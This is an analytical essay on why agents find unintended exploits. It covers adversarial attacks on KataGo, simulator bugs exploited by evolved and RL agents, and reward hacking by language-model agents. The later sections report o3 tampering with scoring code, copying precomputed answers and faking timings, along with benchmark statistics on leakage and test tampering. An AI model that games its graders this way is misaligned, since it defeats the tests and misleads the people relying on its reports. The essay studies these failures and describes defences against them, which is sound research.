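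Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzles, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle built from common mechanics, it wrote out the hidden rules before making its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below the older model. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on this genre of puzzle, although he can't tell from his test what Anthropic used. We would expect someone who has played many such games to know the rules before the first move, and to do poorly when the rules are unusual, as in the princess game.

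The Foundation suspected something similar with its older puzzles, whose data uses numbers to stand for colours. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right colours in its reasoning although the prompt hadn't mentioned the benchmark or the colour code. The Foundation concluded that the model's training data included a lot of this material.

We don't know how much of GPT-6 Astra's gain came from each of three possible causes: practice with similar games, better general reasoning, and better notes. To separate them, we would need to test every model with the same memory setup on new games of a kind no developer had prepared for. It would also be useful to compare the models with small children, because the adult testers had decades of experience with screens and puzzles beyond the core knowledge that the games assume.

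Scores in newer results still depend on the harness. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported in December that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with the provider's memory features and 70.3 percent with the Standard harness. The model dates from 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). The best Standard score was Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2 percent, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 percent with its adapter and 49.8 percent without it. The prize for the best research paper went to a method that lets a model use code to search the complete record of what it has seen and done.

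### A danger that people can see on a Go board

KataGo learned Go mainly by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human player, but it has a weakness that lack of practice can't explain. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary, a program trained only to beat KataGo, that exploits this weakness. In its main attack, the adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it.

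The attack could succeed even when KataGo examined up to ten million continuations for each move. Extra search helps a program like this only if its evaluations of positions are roughly right. If the network rates a doomed ring of stones as safe, the moves that would rescue it appear to gain nothing, so the search examines other moves instead. Self-play probably didn't correct this error because both sides shared it, so neither exploited it.

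One of the researchers, a Go expert with the adversary's games to study, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and won convincingly against a range of superhuman programs. This result comes from only one player. The adversary's search found the attack, and the expert then understood it well enough to repeat it. The weakness may have been hard to find even though it was easy to recognise, since Go players had been playing against strong programs for years, apparently without discovering it.

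KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by adding positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested two of the resulting versions. A retrained adversary won 65 percent of its games against the December 2023 version, with KataGo examining 4,096 continuations per move. The developer added more positions in February 2024. Another adversary won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 version, although KataGo now examined 65,536 continuations per move. Both rates are below what the original attack achieved against an undefended KataGo, so the training had some effect. The two tests used different adversaries and different versions of KataGo, so we can't attribute the drop from 65 to 56 percent to the extra search.

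The new attacks still relied on rings, but the last adversary made a larger, more oblong one, and the patterns of stones inside the rings varied between attacks. The researchers say that these patterns hardly affect correct play and that humans can handle all of them easily. A person who understands why a surrounded ring is in danger can apply the idea to a ring of any shape. KataGo seems to have learned something more closely tied to the examples in its extra training. The researchers also retrained each adversary from an earlier one that already played this kind of attack, so none had to discover it from scratch.

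People may have such blind spots on a Go board too. Nobody has tested this by training a program over a huge number of games against one frozen copy of a human professional, roughly as the adversary was trained against KataGo. If somebody could, the program might well find moves that look absurd to everyone except that professional. But a real professional, unlike a frozen copy, would start to get suspicious after losing the same way twice.

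## Why a simulator bug can be cheaper to find than the intended plan

People's knowledge of objects helps them finish a platform game quickly, but it also keeps them from trying things that could never work in the real world, such as dragging a box across the floor while standing on it. A simulator is a program that calculates how objects move, but it only approximates physics, so a few of those things do work there. Agents trained in simulators have exploited such errors since at least 1994, often to their designers' surprise.

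### Learning from the score alone

These agents typically have a low-level policy, which maps raw observations to elementary actions such as joint torques or key presses. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy, one of the simplest methods available, to train such policies to play Atari games. Each policy was a neural network with about 1.7 million weights that took in four recent screen images, shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels, and output a joystick movement.

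Training began with random weights. In each round, the computer made 798 copies of the network, added random noise to each copy's weights and had each one play a game. It then ranked the copies by score and moved the original network towards an average of the 50 best, with the top copies counting most.

The noise makes the copies press different buttons in the same situation. If one copy happens to do something that scores well, the adjusted network becomes slightly more likely to do it, and the next round of copies tries variations on it. Other reinforcement learners put the randomness in the actions. Their policy gives each action a probability, the agent draws one, and training raises the probability of actions that brought more reward than expected. Both methods favour whatever behaviour came before a good score, regardless of why it scored well.

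A simulator uses the current positions and speeds of its objects, plus the agent's action, to calculate the situation a fraction of a second later. A box might slide along the floor or, if the collision code has an error, sink into the floor and shoot out again. To the policy, both are ordinary transitions from one set of numbers to another, and nothing in its input marks the second as a mistake.

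A person doesn't consider a simulator bug and the intended plan on equal terms. Someone who thinks of the task as moving a box across a floor has already assumed that the floor is solid, so they never consider moves that depend on sinking into it. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They attribute the problem more to "a failure of abstraction" than to the bug itself, and they expect the same trouble outside simulators, for instance if the designers of a traffic-routing system assume that its software has no security holes. Concepts such as "leg" and "ground" save a designer a great deal of thought and are accurate in nearly every situation, but they leave out the few in which the simulator behaves differently. An agent that searches among torques can still reach those situations.

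### A short glitch and a long plan

Suppose an agent chooses among four actions at every step and starts with all four equally likely. One sequence of five actions triggers a glitch that earns the full score. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences of that length, so the agent needs about 1,000 tries on average to find it. The intended plan also earns the full score, but it takes forty actions, and there are 4⁴⁰, or about 10²⁴, sequences of that length. At a billion tries a second, the agent would need about 38 million years on average to find the intended plan.

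The designer thinks of her plan as four subgoals, such as fetching a ramp, putting it against a wall, climbing it and jumping down on the other side. If she considers five options for each, she has 5⁴ = 625 plans to choose from, fewer than the number of tries the agent needs to find the glitch. But the glitch isn't among those plans, because none of her options refers to individual actions.

Feedback at every step shortens this search, as it did for the twelve-step plan. If the designer rewards each correct action as soon as the agent takes it, the agent needs about four tries per action, or about 160 for all forty. A designer who hasn't thought of the glitch won't reward its steps, so the glitch still takes about 1,000 tries to find, and the intended plan is now easier to find than the glitch.

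| What the designer rewards | Average tries for the glitch | Average tries for the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final result | 1,024 | about 10²⁴ |
| Each of the four subgoals | 1,024 | about 4.2 million |
| Every correct action | 1,024 | 160 |

In the middle row, each subgoal takes ten actions. Rewarding the subgoals makes the plan much easier to find, but finding it still takes about 4,000 times as many tries as finding the glitch. In this example, the designer would have to reward roughly every third action to make the plan easier to find than the glitch. The glitch's advantage depends on both how often the agent gets feedback and how it represents the task.

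The example also treats the plan as one exact sequence, although many slightly different sequences would usually achieve the same result. About 10²¹ of the forty-action sequences would have to work before an agent acting at random was as likely to find the plan as the glitch. If the glitch works from anywhere, an agent that takes 240 random actions in an episode has 236 places to start it, and will trigger it by luck in roughly one episode in five.

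*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which one kind of solution had far more working variants than another. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved the controls of small two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. In the textbook solution, each light sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, which steers the robot towards the light. Many of the evolved robots instead spun in loops that drifted towards the light. An extremely large share of the possible settings produced spinning, while the textbook solution needed a delicate balance that only a tiny share provided. Spinning was also more reliable at high speed and on robots with slightly different hardware, so it probably succeeded because it performed better as well as because it was easier to find.

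### Bugs that evolution found

Lehman and colleagues gathered their cases from researchers in digital evolution, who copy and mutate programs or simulated creatures and often keep the ones that score best. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks setting the torque at each joint. The simulator he used to evolve swimming relied on the Euler method, which treats speeds and forces as constant between time steps. This works well for ordinary movement, but errors build up when something moves fast. Some creatures twitched small body parts rapidly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at impossible speeds.

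He had similar trouble with jumping. Creatures that knocked two of their own corners together in a certain way set off an error in the collision code, which threw them into the air.

Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. The longer steps let their lowest cells sink into the ground before the simulator checked for a collision and pushed them out. The repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

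Some of these bugs probably had intermediate rewards of their own. A slightly faster twitch may have added slightly more speed, and each lost cell made the time step a little longer. If so, evolution could reach the exploit through small changes that each improved the score, much as an agent learns a forty-action plan when every correct action earns a reward. These intermediate rewards would be an unintended side effect of rewarding speed, which rises gradually whether the creature is swimming better or accumulating more errors.

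Robert Feldt's 1997 experiment is a clear example of an exploit that took little searching to find. He was evolving software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier, and he scored it partly on how little mechanical stress the landing caused. He expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. They applied a force so large that the number did not fit in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress.

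An engineer who knows that the number stands for a force on a plane and its pilot has good reason not to try enormous values, but a program that mutates numbers without that knowledge may reach one in only a few mutations. Lehman and colleagues don't report how many generations the exploits by Sims's and Cheney's creatures took, so it isn't clear whether those were equally easy to find.

### A bug behind the first level

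In the Atari game Q*bert, the agents that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained also found a bug, but only after playing the game properly. The reward was the game's own score. In the best run, the final policy completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. Instead of moving on to the second level, the game made the platforms blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million before time ran out. The researchers couldn't explain why the game did this. According to Lehman and colleagues, the previous best score by a program was around 24,000, and even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, hadn't known about the bug.

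The bug took a lot of computation to find. Chrabaszcz and colleagues made three training runs, each lasting ten hours on 400 processors. That allowed up to thousands of updates, each based on 798 games, so a single run could involve more than a million games. After two hours, no run averaged more than 8,000 points. The final averages were 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137, so only one run had found the bug, and even its policy failed to trigger the bug in 22 of 30 test games. Three more runs with a different evolution strategy, developed at OpenAI, reached 12,775 at best.

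The five-action glitch in the example was available from the start, but an agent can reach the Q*bert bug only after finishing a level. An untrained agent therefore has to search at least as much to find the bug as to find the intended plan for the first level. Once an agent can finish the level, each round of training tries hundreds of slightly different ways of doing so, and one of them may trigger the bug. The other way to earn more points is to learn the second level, which could easily take longer than finding the bug.

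The same agents found another trick in Q*bert. An agent standing at the edge beside an enemy would jump off, and the enemy would follow and die. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the jump costs a life, but the points for the enemy are enough to earn a new one, which would make the trick a clever use of the rules, like the boat's loop in CoastRunners. Lehman and colleagues write instead that the game fails to count the lost life, and that this was a known bug. If they are right, people had found at least one of the two bugs before any program did, so people can find some glitches despite their expectations.

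A strategy that is easy to find may not be especially good. In Seaquest, a submarine game, most runs settled on diving to the seabed and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues call this an easy-to-reach local optimum, a strategy that scores better than anything close to it. It beats random play by enough that the search has trouble leaving it. The designers' plan and any hidden bugs are both further away.

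### Riding a box

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) reports how much training its agents needed for each new strategy, including an exploit. Two teams of agents were trained to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Touching the objects earned no reward. Each episode had 240 steps, and for the first 96 the seekers couldn't move and neither team received any reward.

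At first, the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to drag ramps to the shelters and jump in. After only 10 million more, the hiders began moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there.

The researchers expected no new strategies after the hiders learned to lock the ramps. But by 380 million episodes, the seekers were taking a box to a locked ramp, climbing the ramp onto the box and riding the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let an agent push itself in any direction even when it wasn't on the ground, and any object it was gripping moved with it. A person standing on a real box can't drag it along, because their feet push back on the box as hard as they pull it forward. The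 hiders eventually learned to lock every box before building their shelter.

The figure of 380 million episodes overstates how hard box surfing was to find, because seekers that could use a ramp had little to gain from riding a box while the ramps were free. The hiders began locking the ramps away at roughly 110 million episodes. Surfing appeared about 270 million episodes later, over three times as long as the seekers took to learn ordinary ramp use after the first shelters went up. In this game, the exploit needed more searching than a legitimate strategy with the same purpose.

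Surfing was still a natural next step for these seekers. They could already move objects and climb ramps, so they had to combine those skills and add one new move. The locked ramps had removed the easier way in. An untrained agent would have had to get the entire sequence right by luck before it got any benefit.

Some learners never got close to finding the bug. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* reports that when the team used 8,000 or 16,000 short pieces of play for each policy update, instead of the standard 64,000, training didn't reach the stage where the hiders lock away the ramps. In an arena without inner walls, where the objects and agents always started in the same places, only two of the six stages appeared. This fits Krakovna and colleagues' point that a better learning algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss, so the weaker one may end up closer to what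 the designer wanted.

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a list compiled from many sources, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of other ways the hide-and-seek agents exploited the simulator. Hiders abused the contact physics to remove ramps from the arena. Seekers could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Before the researchers added a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases took a box and ran with it endlessly.

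### When the reward changes slightly

Baker and colleagues also tried games about food, which give unusually direct evidence of how the task affects the difficulty of finding a strategy. In one version, the seekers earned points by collecting food pellets and the hiders lost the same amount. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food, but the hiders never did. After about 70 billion training samples, they were pushing the seekers into a corner while the seekers still couldn't move, then walling them in with boxes.

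This strategy needed no error in the physics, but the researchers found it completely surprising. How much training it took depended on a small penalty for hiders that went too close to the outer walls. In the original version, the penalty applied only after the preparation phase. Without the penalty, the trap appeared after 35 billion samples. When the penalty applied throughout the episode, the hiders learned to push the seekers from a distance with a long box, and the trap took 140 billion samples to appear.

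In a different food game, the hiders did build a large fort. Whenever a hider ate the food there, more appeared somewhere else in a central square, so the fort had to enclose the whole square. Enlarging the square slightly made this plan much harder for the agents to find, though the plan hardly changed in the designers' terms. When the square was one-sixth as wide as the arena, the agents needed about 15 billion samples to find it. At one-fifth, they needed about 45 billion. At one-quarter, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort to protect themselves.

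### The arm that moved the table

Another well-known case involves a robot arm, although few details of it survive. In OpenAI's FetchPush task, an arm with its fingers locked together has to push a box to a target on a table. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines the goal as the box's desired position in three coordinates. According to OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research*, the reward is −1 until the box reaches the target and 0 once it has. The reward does not depend on how the box gets there.

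*Specification Gaming Examples* attributes the case to Chopra, who described it in 2018 in an online discussion of OpenAI's code. The arm brought the box to the target by moving the table. The entry doesn't give the amount of training.

The arm's training method may have helped it find this exploit. Chopra used hindsight experience replay. When the box ends up in the wrong place, this method also trains the policy as though that place had been the target, so almost any attempt that moves the box counts as a success for some target. That would include a shove that moved the table and the box together. The method makes rare rewards easier to learn from, and it may also have made the exploit easier to learn. This is only a plausible reconstruction, since the entry doesn't describe how the behaviour developed.

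OpenAI also offers a version of the task with dense rewards, which give feedback before the box reaches the target. These would make pushing easier to learn, but they wouldn't necessarily discourage moving the table. If the reward depends only on the distance between the box and the target, the arm gets the same reward whether it reduces that distance by pushing the box or by moving the table. Extra feedback favours the intended plan only if it rewards something the exploit doesn't achieve.

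### What the collections leave out

These stories were published because they surprised someone, so they don't show that agents in simulators usually find a bug before they find the intended plan. A simulated creature that learned to walk as intended would have been left out at every stage of selection. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for anecdotes, received 90 submissions and published 32 of them as a "greatest hits" collection. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, Victoria Krakovna's introduction to her list, limits the list to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". News coverage narrows the selection further. Boing Boing recommended Krakovna's list as "incredibly fun-to-read" and picked out entries, including the arm that moved the table.

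Publishing habits can also hide exploits. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually fix a bug, rerun the experiment and report only the final version. Most ordinary papers therefore omit exploits, and collections of exploits leave out successes, so we can't use either to estimate how often agents exploit simulators. OpenAI's researchers write that it happens "quite often", but they give no count. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often their systems surprise them, though a survey would measure the researchers' expectations as much as the systems' behaviour.

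Single studies that report all their runs give a better idea of how often agents exploit bugs. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested eight games and reported finding bugs in one. In Pong, all three runs with OpenAI's evolution strategy won every test game 21–0, as a good player would. Simulated robot arms trained on the FetchPush task usually learn to push or roll the box, as the designers intended. Of the six main stages in hide-and-seek, only box surfing and the defence against it depended on a flaw in the simulator. These are only a few tasks, but in most of them the agents found strategies that the designers would have recognised as playing the game.

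In one of Lehman and colleagues' cases, the unintended strategy clearly took more searching than the intended one. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target. A change to the simulator accidentally disabled the arm's main motor, and evolution then took five times as long. The arm still reached its targets by turning its elbow slowly away from them and then whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round. The same trick would presumably have been possible while the motor worked, but turning with the motor was much easier to find.

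As with the boat in CoastRunners, an agent's final behaviour doesn't show which strategy it would have found first. After Sims fixed his simulator, his creatures evolved many realistic ways of moving. Cheney's soft robots eventually crawled like inchworms and galloped rather like horses, with stiff material where an animal has bone. Evolution could evidently find solutions that people recognise. Strategies that exploited bugs may have prevailed earlier because evolution found them sooner, or because they scored much higher than anything else.

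To separate these explanations, researchers could put a known glitch into a simulator, give it the same score as the intended plan, and record how many episodes pass before each first appears. They could then vary the length of the glitch, how exact the agent's actions must be, and how often the agent is rewarded for partial progress on the plan. If the glitch appears first because it is short, more frequent rewards for the plan should shrink its lead and eventually make the plan appear first. If the glitch still appears first when every useful step of the plan earns a reward, its length can't be the whole explanation.

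## Which exploits language-model agents find

The agents in those simulators began training with random weights, so nothing led them to try a sensible plan before exploiting a bug. A language model, by contrast, first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of human writing. This gives the model a prior over courses of action that reflects what people write about, and people have written a great deal about cheating. Changing a failed test, copying a stored answer and using a gap in the tax rules all have names, and many texts explain how to do them.

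An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose the command that changes a test is 20 tokens long, and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.8. The model would then write the whole command about once in 87 attempts. Suppose also that the scoring program has a bug that only one 12-digit number triggers. If the model gives every digit the same probability, it has a one in a trillion chance of writing that number. An agent that typed characters at random would find the number far more easily than the command, because the number is shorter.

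The model's actions are also more abstract than joint torques or key presses. One command can replace a file or run a program, and the model can reason in words before choosing it. If that reasoning includes "the checker never opens this file", the model has reached in one step what a low-level policy would need a long run of lucky actions to discover.

If this account is right, language-model agents should mostly find human-legible exploits, which a person can describe in ordinary concepts and recognise as cheating. But the account only describes where the search begins. Developers usually then train the model with reinforcement learning, which favours strategies that score well, whether or not anyone has a name for them.

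### What o3 tried

Some of the best-documented cases come from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting the reward or its measurement instead of doing the task. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had been testing models on software and AI research tasks. It focused on o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, because it had many examples of that model reward hacking.

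In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its code found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated and returned it. The code also interfered with the timing, so it appeared to take almost no time. In other runs, o3 changed the meaning of "equal" so that every comparison succeeded, or replaced the scoring function with one that always gave full marks. Writing these exploits takes considerable skill, but they are easy to describe as copying the answer, stopping the clock and changing how the work is marked.

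o3 cheated much more often on some tasks than on others. METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of runs on one collection of tasks, HCAST. It was more than 43 times as common on another, RE-Bench, or about 30 percent of runs, and on one RE-Bench task METR eventually found it in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have primed the model to think of bypassing it. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and o3 used different supporting software for them.

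METR also counted how often o3 planned to cheat in its first response. The task, as BlueDot describes it, was to make a fine-tuning script run faster while keeping the final model weights the same within a tolerance. METR tested four different instructions in the prompt, running each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference, and it still cheated in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

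At a rate of 70 percent, o3 needs about 1.4 attempts on average to produce a cheating plan, whereas most of the long Q*bert training runs never found that game's bug. This comparison ignores the computation that went into o3 beforehand, but it shows how much of the search was done before o3 received any feedback from this task.

On a task about programming contests, o3 often assumed that the answers were stored with the problems and wrote code to read them, but no answers were there. The task could not have rewarded this idea, so o3 must have acquired it earlier. METR suspects that the habit came from earlier reinforcement learning, which may have rewarded looking for stored answers. If so, the case is good evidence that o3 had a strong prior for this exploit, but much weaker evidence that the prior came from human writing.

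o3 could also recognise some of its exploits as cheating. When METR asked whether its plan to copy the precomputed answer was what the user intended, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten, although on some other tasks it reliably answered "yes". METR contrasts this with the CoastRunners agent, which couldn't have known that it was cheating.

People who worked on METR's tasks could earn money for a high score, yet METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. The others presumably had the concepts needed to think of cheating that way. A cheating rate therefore reflects both how easily someone finds an exploit and how willing they are to use it, so a rate of zero doesn't show that the exploit is hard to find.

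### Familiar ways to cheat

METR chose which examples to show, so a systematic count is useful. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models, the newest from late 2025, on office-like work such as cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up programs and rebuilding damaged files. Every task had an honest solution. The test software recorded each command and file access, and fixed rules sorted the exploits into six categories, each with an everyday counterpart.

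| Category | What the agent does | Everyday counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Takes the answer from files left near the task | Reading an answer sheet left on a desk |
| Tampering | Changes the code or settings that do the measuring | Adjusting the scales |
| Sequence manipulation | Skips required steps or fakes their results | Signing off checks that nobody made |
| Proxy gaming | Satisfies a format check or stand-in measure without the substance | Filling in a form with meaningless answers |
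| Special-casing | Fits the solution to the visible tests | Memorising the practice paper |
| Denial of evaluation | Crashes or stalls the grading | Setting off the fire alarm before an exam |

Sequence manipulation was the most common type of exploit, at 31 percent. Leakage is second in Thaman's text, at 24 percent, but a chart caption lists tampering second.

In one task, the agent had to extract certain records from a large log. Doing this honestly took about eight commands. In one run, o3 used only two: it listed the files, noticed one that already contained the answers, and copied them. The shortcut was short only because o3 could act through commands and could guess a file's contents from its name.

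Among models that show their reasoning, 72 percent of exploit episodes included an explicit rationale, usually about efficiency or lack of time. Thaman flagged episodes from commands and files rather than from stated reasoning, so the figure isn't high merely because episodes with a rationale were easier to flag. The models could put most of what they were doing into words, although a written rationale may not reflect what produced the behaviour.

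Two of the 13 models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share the same architecture and pretraining. After pretraining, V3's developers relied mainly on examples of good answers, while R1-Zero's training moved directly to reinforcement learning. V3 exploited the tasks in 0.6 percent of cases (95 percent interval 0.1 to 2.6) and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent (10.0 to 18.5). Pretraining can't explain this gap, though it may explain why the exploits are familiar ones. Thaman treats the comparison as strong evidence about the two training methods as a whole, since they differ in more than the use of reinforcement learning.

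Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, more distractions and tighter limits, but left the same exploits available. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 commands instead of 12, and all 13 models cheated more. R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had not cheated on the standard versions, reached 1.8 percent. This comes close to the experiment that would settle the argument about simulator glitches, because it made the honest plan harder to find without changing the exploits. But the tighter limits may also have increased the incentive to use exploits the models had already found.

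Familiar exploits like these are fairly easy to block in advance. Thaman moved the grading out of the agent's reach, removed stray files, randomised intermediate outputs and checked each step. These changes cut the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, and the models still succeeded at the tasks about as often as before.

### A boat race in text

In CoastRunners, the loop scored more than the race, so the game couldn't show whether the agent found the race harder. A small game based on CoastRunners comes closer to showing this. It is one of a set of simple grid games from 2017 that *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned into text. A boat earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the designers want it to complete laps. A second score, hidden from the agent, measures its progress round the track.

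These games might have been in the models' training data, so the prompts described only the grid, the agent and its possible moves, not the goal or how to earn points. Qwen3-235B-Thinking inferred that it should follow the track, and averaged 24.1 on the visible score and 48.4 on the hidden one. GPT-5-mini averaged 9.4 on the visible score and 12.7 on the hidden one. In one episode, it eventually settled into stepping on and off a single arrow, and continued after its reasoning noted that it had been going back and forth.

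The researchers then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible score. All of them converged on stepping back and forth. At the two largest sizes, the visible score reached about 22 while the hidden score ended near zero. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a large reasoning model that found laps easily, got about the same visible score by completing them, so a higher score can't explain why the smaller models stepped back and forth instead. The training method compares several attempts from the same starting point and makes the better ones more likely, but none of the attempts it sampled completed laps.

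Çağatan and Zhao attribute the loop to the small models' initial competence, which they say leads the models straight to the nearest reward and stops them exploring further. But they also report that these models scored near the minimum on every game before training. A simpler explanation, which also applied to untrained agents, may be that the loop takes two moves and gives an immediate reward.

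Another reported exploit is doubtful. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0 after the researchers told it to complete laps, and they describe its earlier behaviour as a clear exploit. But that behaviour averaged −19.9 on the visible score, so the model was just playing badly.

In a different game, a tile marked "I" could switch the agent off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking mistook it for an item to collect, walked into it, and concluded after the shutdown that it had picked the item up. An experienced video game player might make the same kind of mistake, which suggests that the model's prior for unfamiliar symbols came from human games.

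### Loopholes in simulated rules

Laws offer a more direct test because there are records of which loopholes people exploited and how regulators closed them. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou et al., 2026) introduces SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. For 32 of these, the researchers removed from real regulations the amendments that had closed known loopholes, and kept those amendments as an answer key.

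Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, read the remaining rules and the scoring criteria, then wrote a plan in ordinary language. The prompt asked for a high score and didn't mention loopholes. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the plan to a fixed list of actions, worked out their consequences under hidden rules and calculated the score. A plan that broke a rule received no reward. Otherwise, its reward depended on its rank among the six plans in that round, with a bonus if it beat the best earlier score. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system wrote a rule to close it and added that rule to the next prompt. Ten rounds produced 60 plans for each rule system.

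Liu and colleagues compared this training with three methods that used the same number of plans but left the model's weights unchanged. One drew all 60 plans from the original model without any feedback. Another showed the model the new rules after each round. The third was an evolutionary search that combined and altered the best plans. The main measure was recall, the share of amendments whose loophole at least one plan exploited.

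| Method | Real rules, first strategy found | Real rules, all strategies | Invented rules, realistic setting | Same rules, fictional setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 44.37% | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Sampling alone | 33.75% | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Evolving the plans | 43.44% | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Showing the new rules | 31.87% | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |

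Sampling alone, which measures the model's prior almost directly, recovered 53.75 percent of the real amendments. Reinforcement learning added 7.5 percentage points. The original model could therefore already reach most of the loopholes that the trained model found within 60 attempts.

A single strategy can achieve high recall partly because one plan can combine many exploits. The simulation of airline ticketing had ten amendments, and one of the trained model's plans exploited the loopholes behind nine of them. It combined tricks, most of which experienced travellers would recognise, such as buying a cheaper connecting ticket and leaving at the connection, travelling with hand luggage only, and keeping frequent-flyer accounts away from unusual bookings.

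Another AI model decided which plans matched which amendments. It agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 pairs, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may give too much credit to broad plans.

In the simulation of American drug-patent rules, the trained model found exploits in the order of the actual reforms. It first found repeated 30-month delays to a generic drug's approval, which Congress limited to one in 2003. It then found deals in which a patent holder pays a generic manufacturer to stay off the market, which a Supreme Court decision opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Its later discoveries included moving patients to a slightly altered product, which Congress has so far only considered restricting.

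This match could be a coincidence. Two reforms in random order would match the historical order half the time. Even with the proposed reforms as a third stage, the chance is one in six, and Liu and colleagues selected this run as a case study. They call the match a tendency rather than a guarantee. It could have arisen because people have written more about the older loopholes. Alternatively, both the companies and the model may have started with the most profitable loophole, in which case the order would come partly from the rules.

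The researchers also tried to keep the model close to the original during training by penalising the relative entropy between the two, which measures how far an agent has moved from its prior. If the loopholes had been very improbable under the original model, a heavy penalty should have kept the trained model from finding them. Average recall was 0.70 without the penalty and between 0.67 and 0.73 with it, even at the highest setting.

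That result fits the idea that the loopholes were already easy for the model to reach, but it comes from only three rule systems. On one of them, recall varied between 0.3 and 0.6 with no clear pattern as the penalty changed. Ten rounds of training may also have changed the model too little for the penalty to matter. Changing how randomly the model sampled had a larger effect. Average recall fell to 0.57 at the least random setting and rose to 0.80 with more random sampling. How widely the model searched around its starting point seems to have mattered more than how far training moved it from that point.

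Four other open models given the same training recovered between 46 and 52 percent of the real amendments, less than the original Qwen model found by sampling alone. On this test, the choice of starting model mattered at least as much as adding reinforcement learning.

### Remembering a law or recognising a loophole

The real loopholes are public knowledge, so a model that has learned about an insider-trading rule and the amendments that fixed it could recall the loophole without searching the rule for gaps. In that case, its discoveries would show only that it remembered the loopholes.

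The remaining 40 rule systems address this. Twenty were invented, each built around one or two of ten kinds of loophole that researchers had described, such as manipulating a threshold or exploiting a vague definition. For the other twenty, Liu and colleagues had a model rewrite the first twenty in fictional settings, such as magical academies and interstellar alliances, while keeping the scoring, the available actions and the logic of the loopholes.

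Recall from sampling alone rose from 44.15 to 60.60 percent in the fictional settings, though it should have fallen if the original model had depended on its memory of real institutions. Sampling also beat reinforcement learning there by 8.5 points. Liu and colleagues explain that these systems have a concentrated weakness that a search finds early, so further rounds add little. That explains a small advantage for reinforcement learning better than it explains a deficit. The deficit may be chance, since 8.5 points is less than the weight of two of the twenty rule systems and the paper gives no margin of error.

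It isn't clear why sampling did so much better once the setting changed. Perhaps realistic descriptions of schools and agencies prompt the model to produce the dutiful plans that people usually write for such places, while a description of a magical academy doesn't. Whatever the reason, the result counts against the idea that the model could only repeat what it knew about particular laws.

The result doesn't show that the model could find a new kind of loophole, because every invented system used a kind already described in the literature. A model familiar with threshold manipulation, for example, only had to recognise it in a fictional setting with wizards. The result is still informative about what a model finds obvious. Human annotators had checked that the planted loopholes were discoverable but not obvious, yet in the fictional versions the first sampled strategy covered 42 percent of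 the corresponding amendments.

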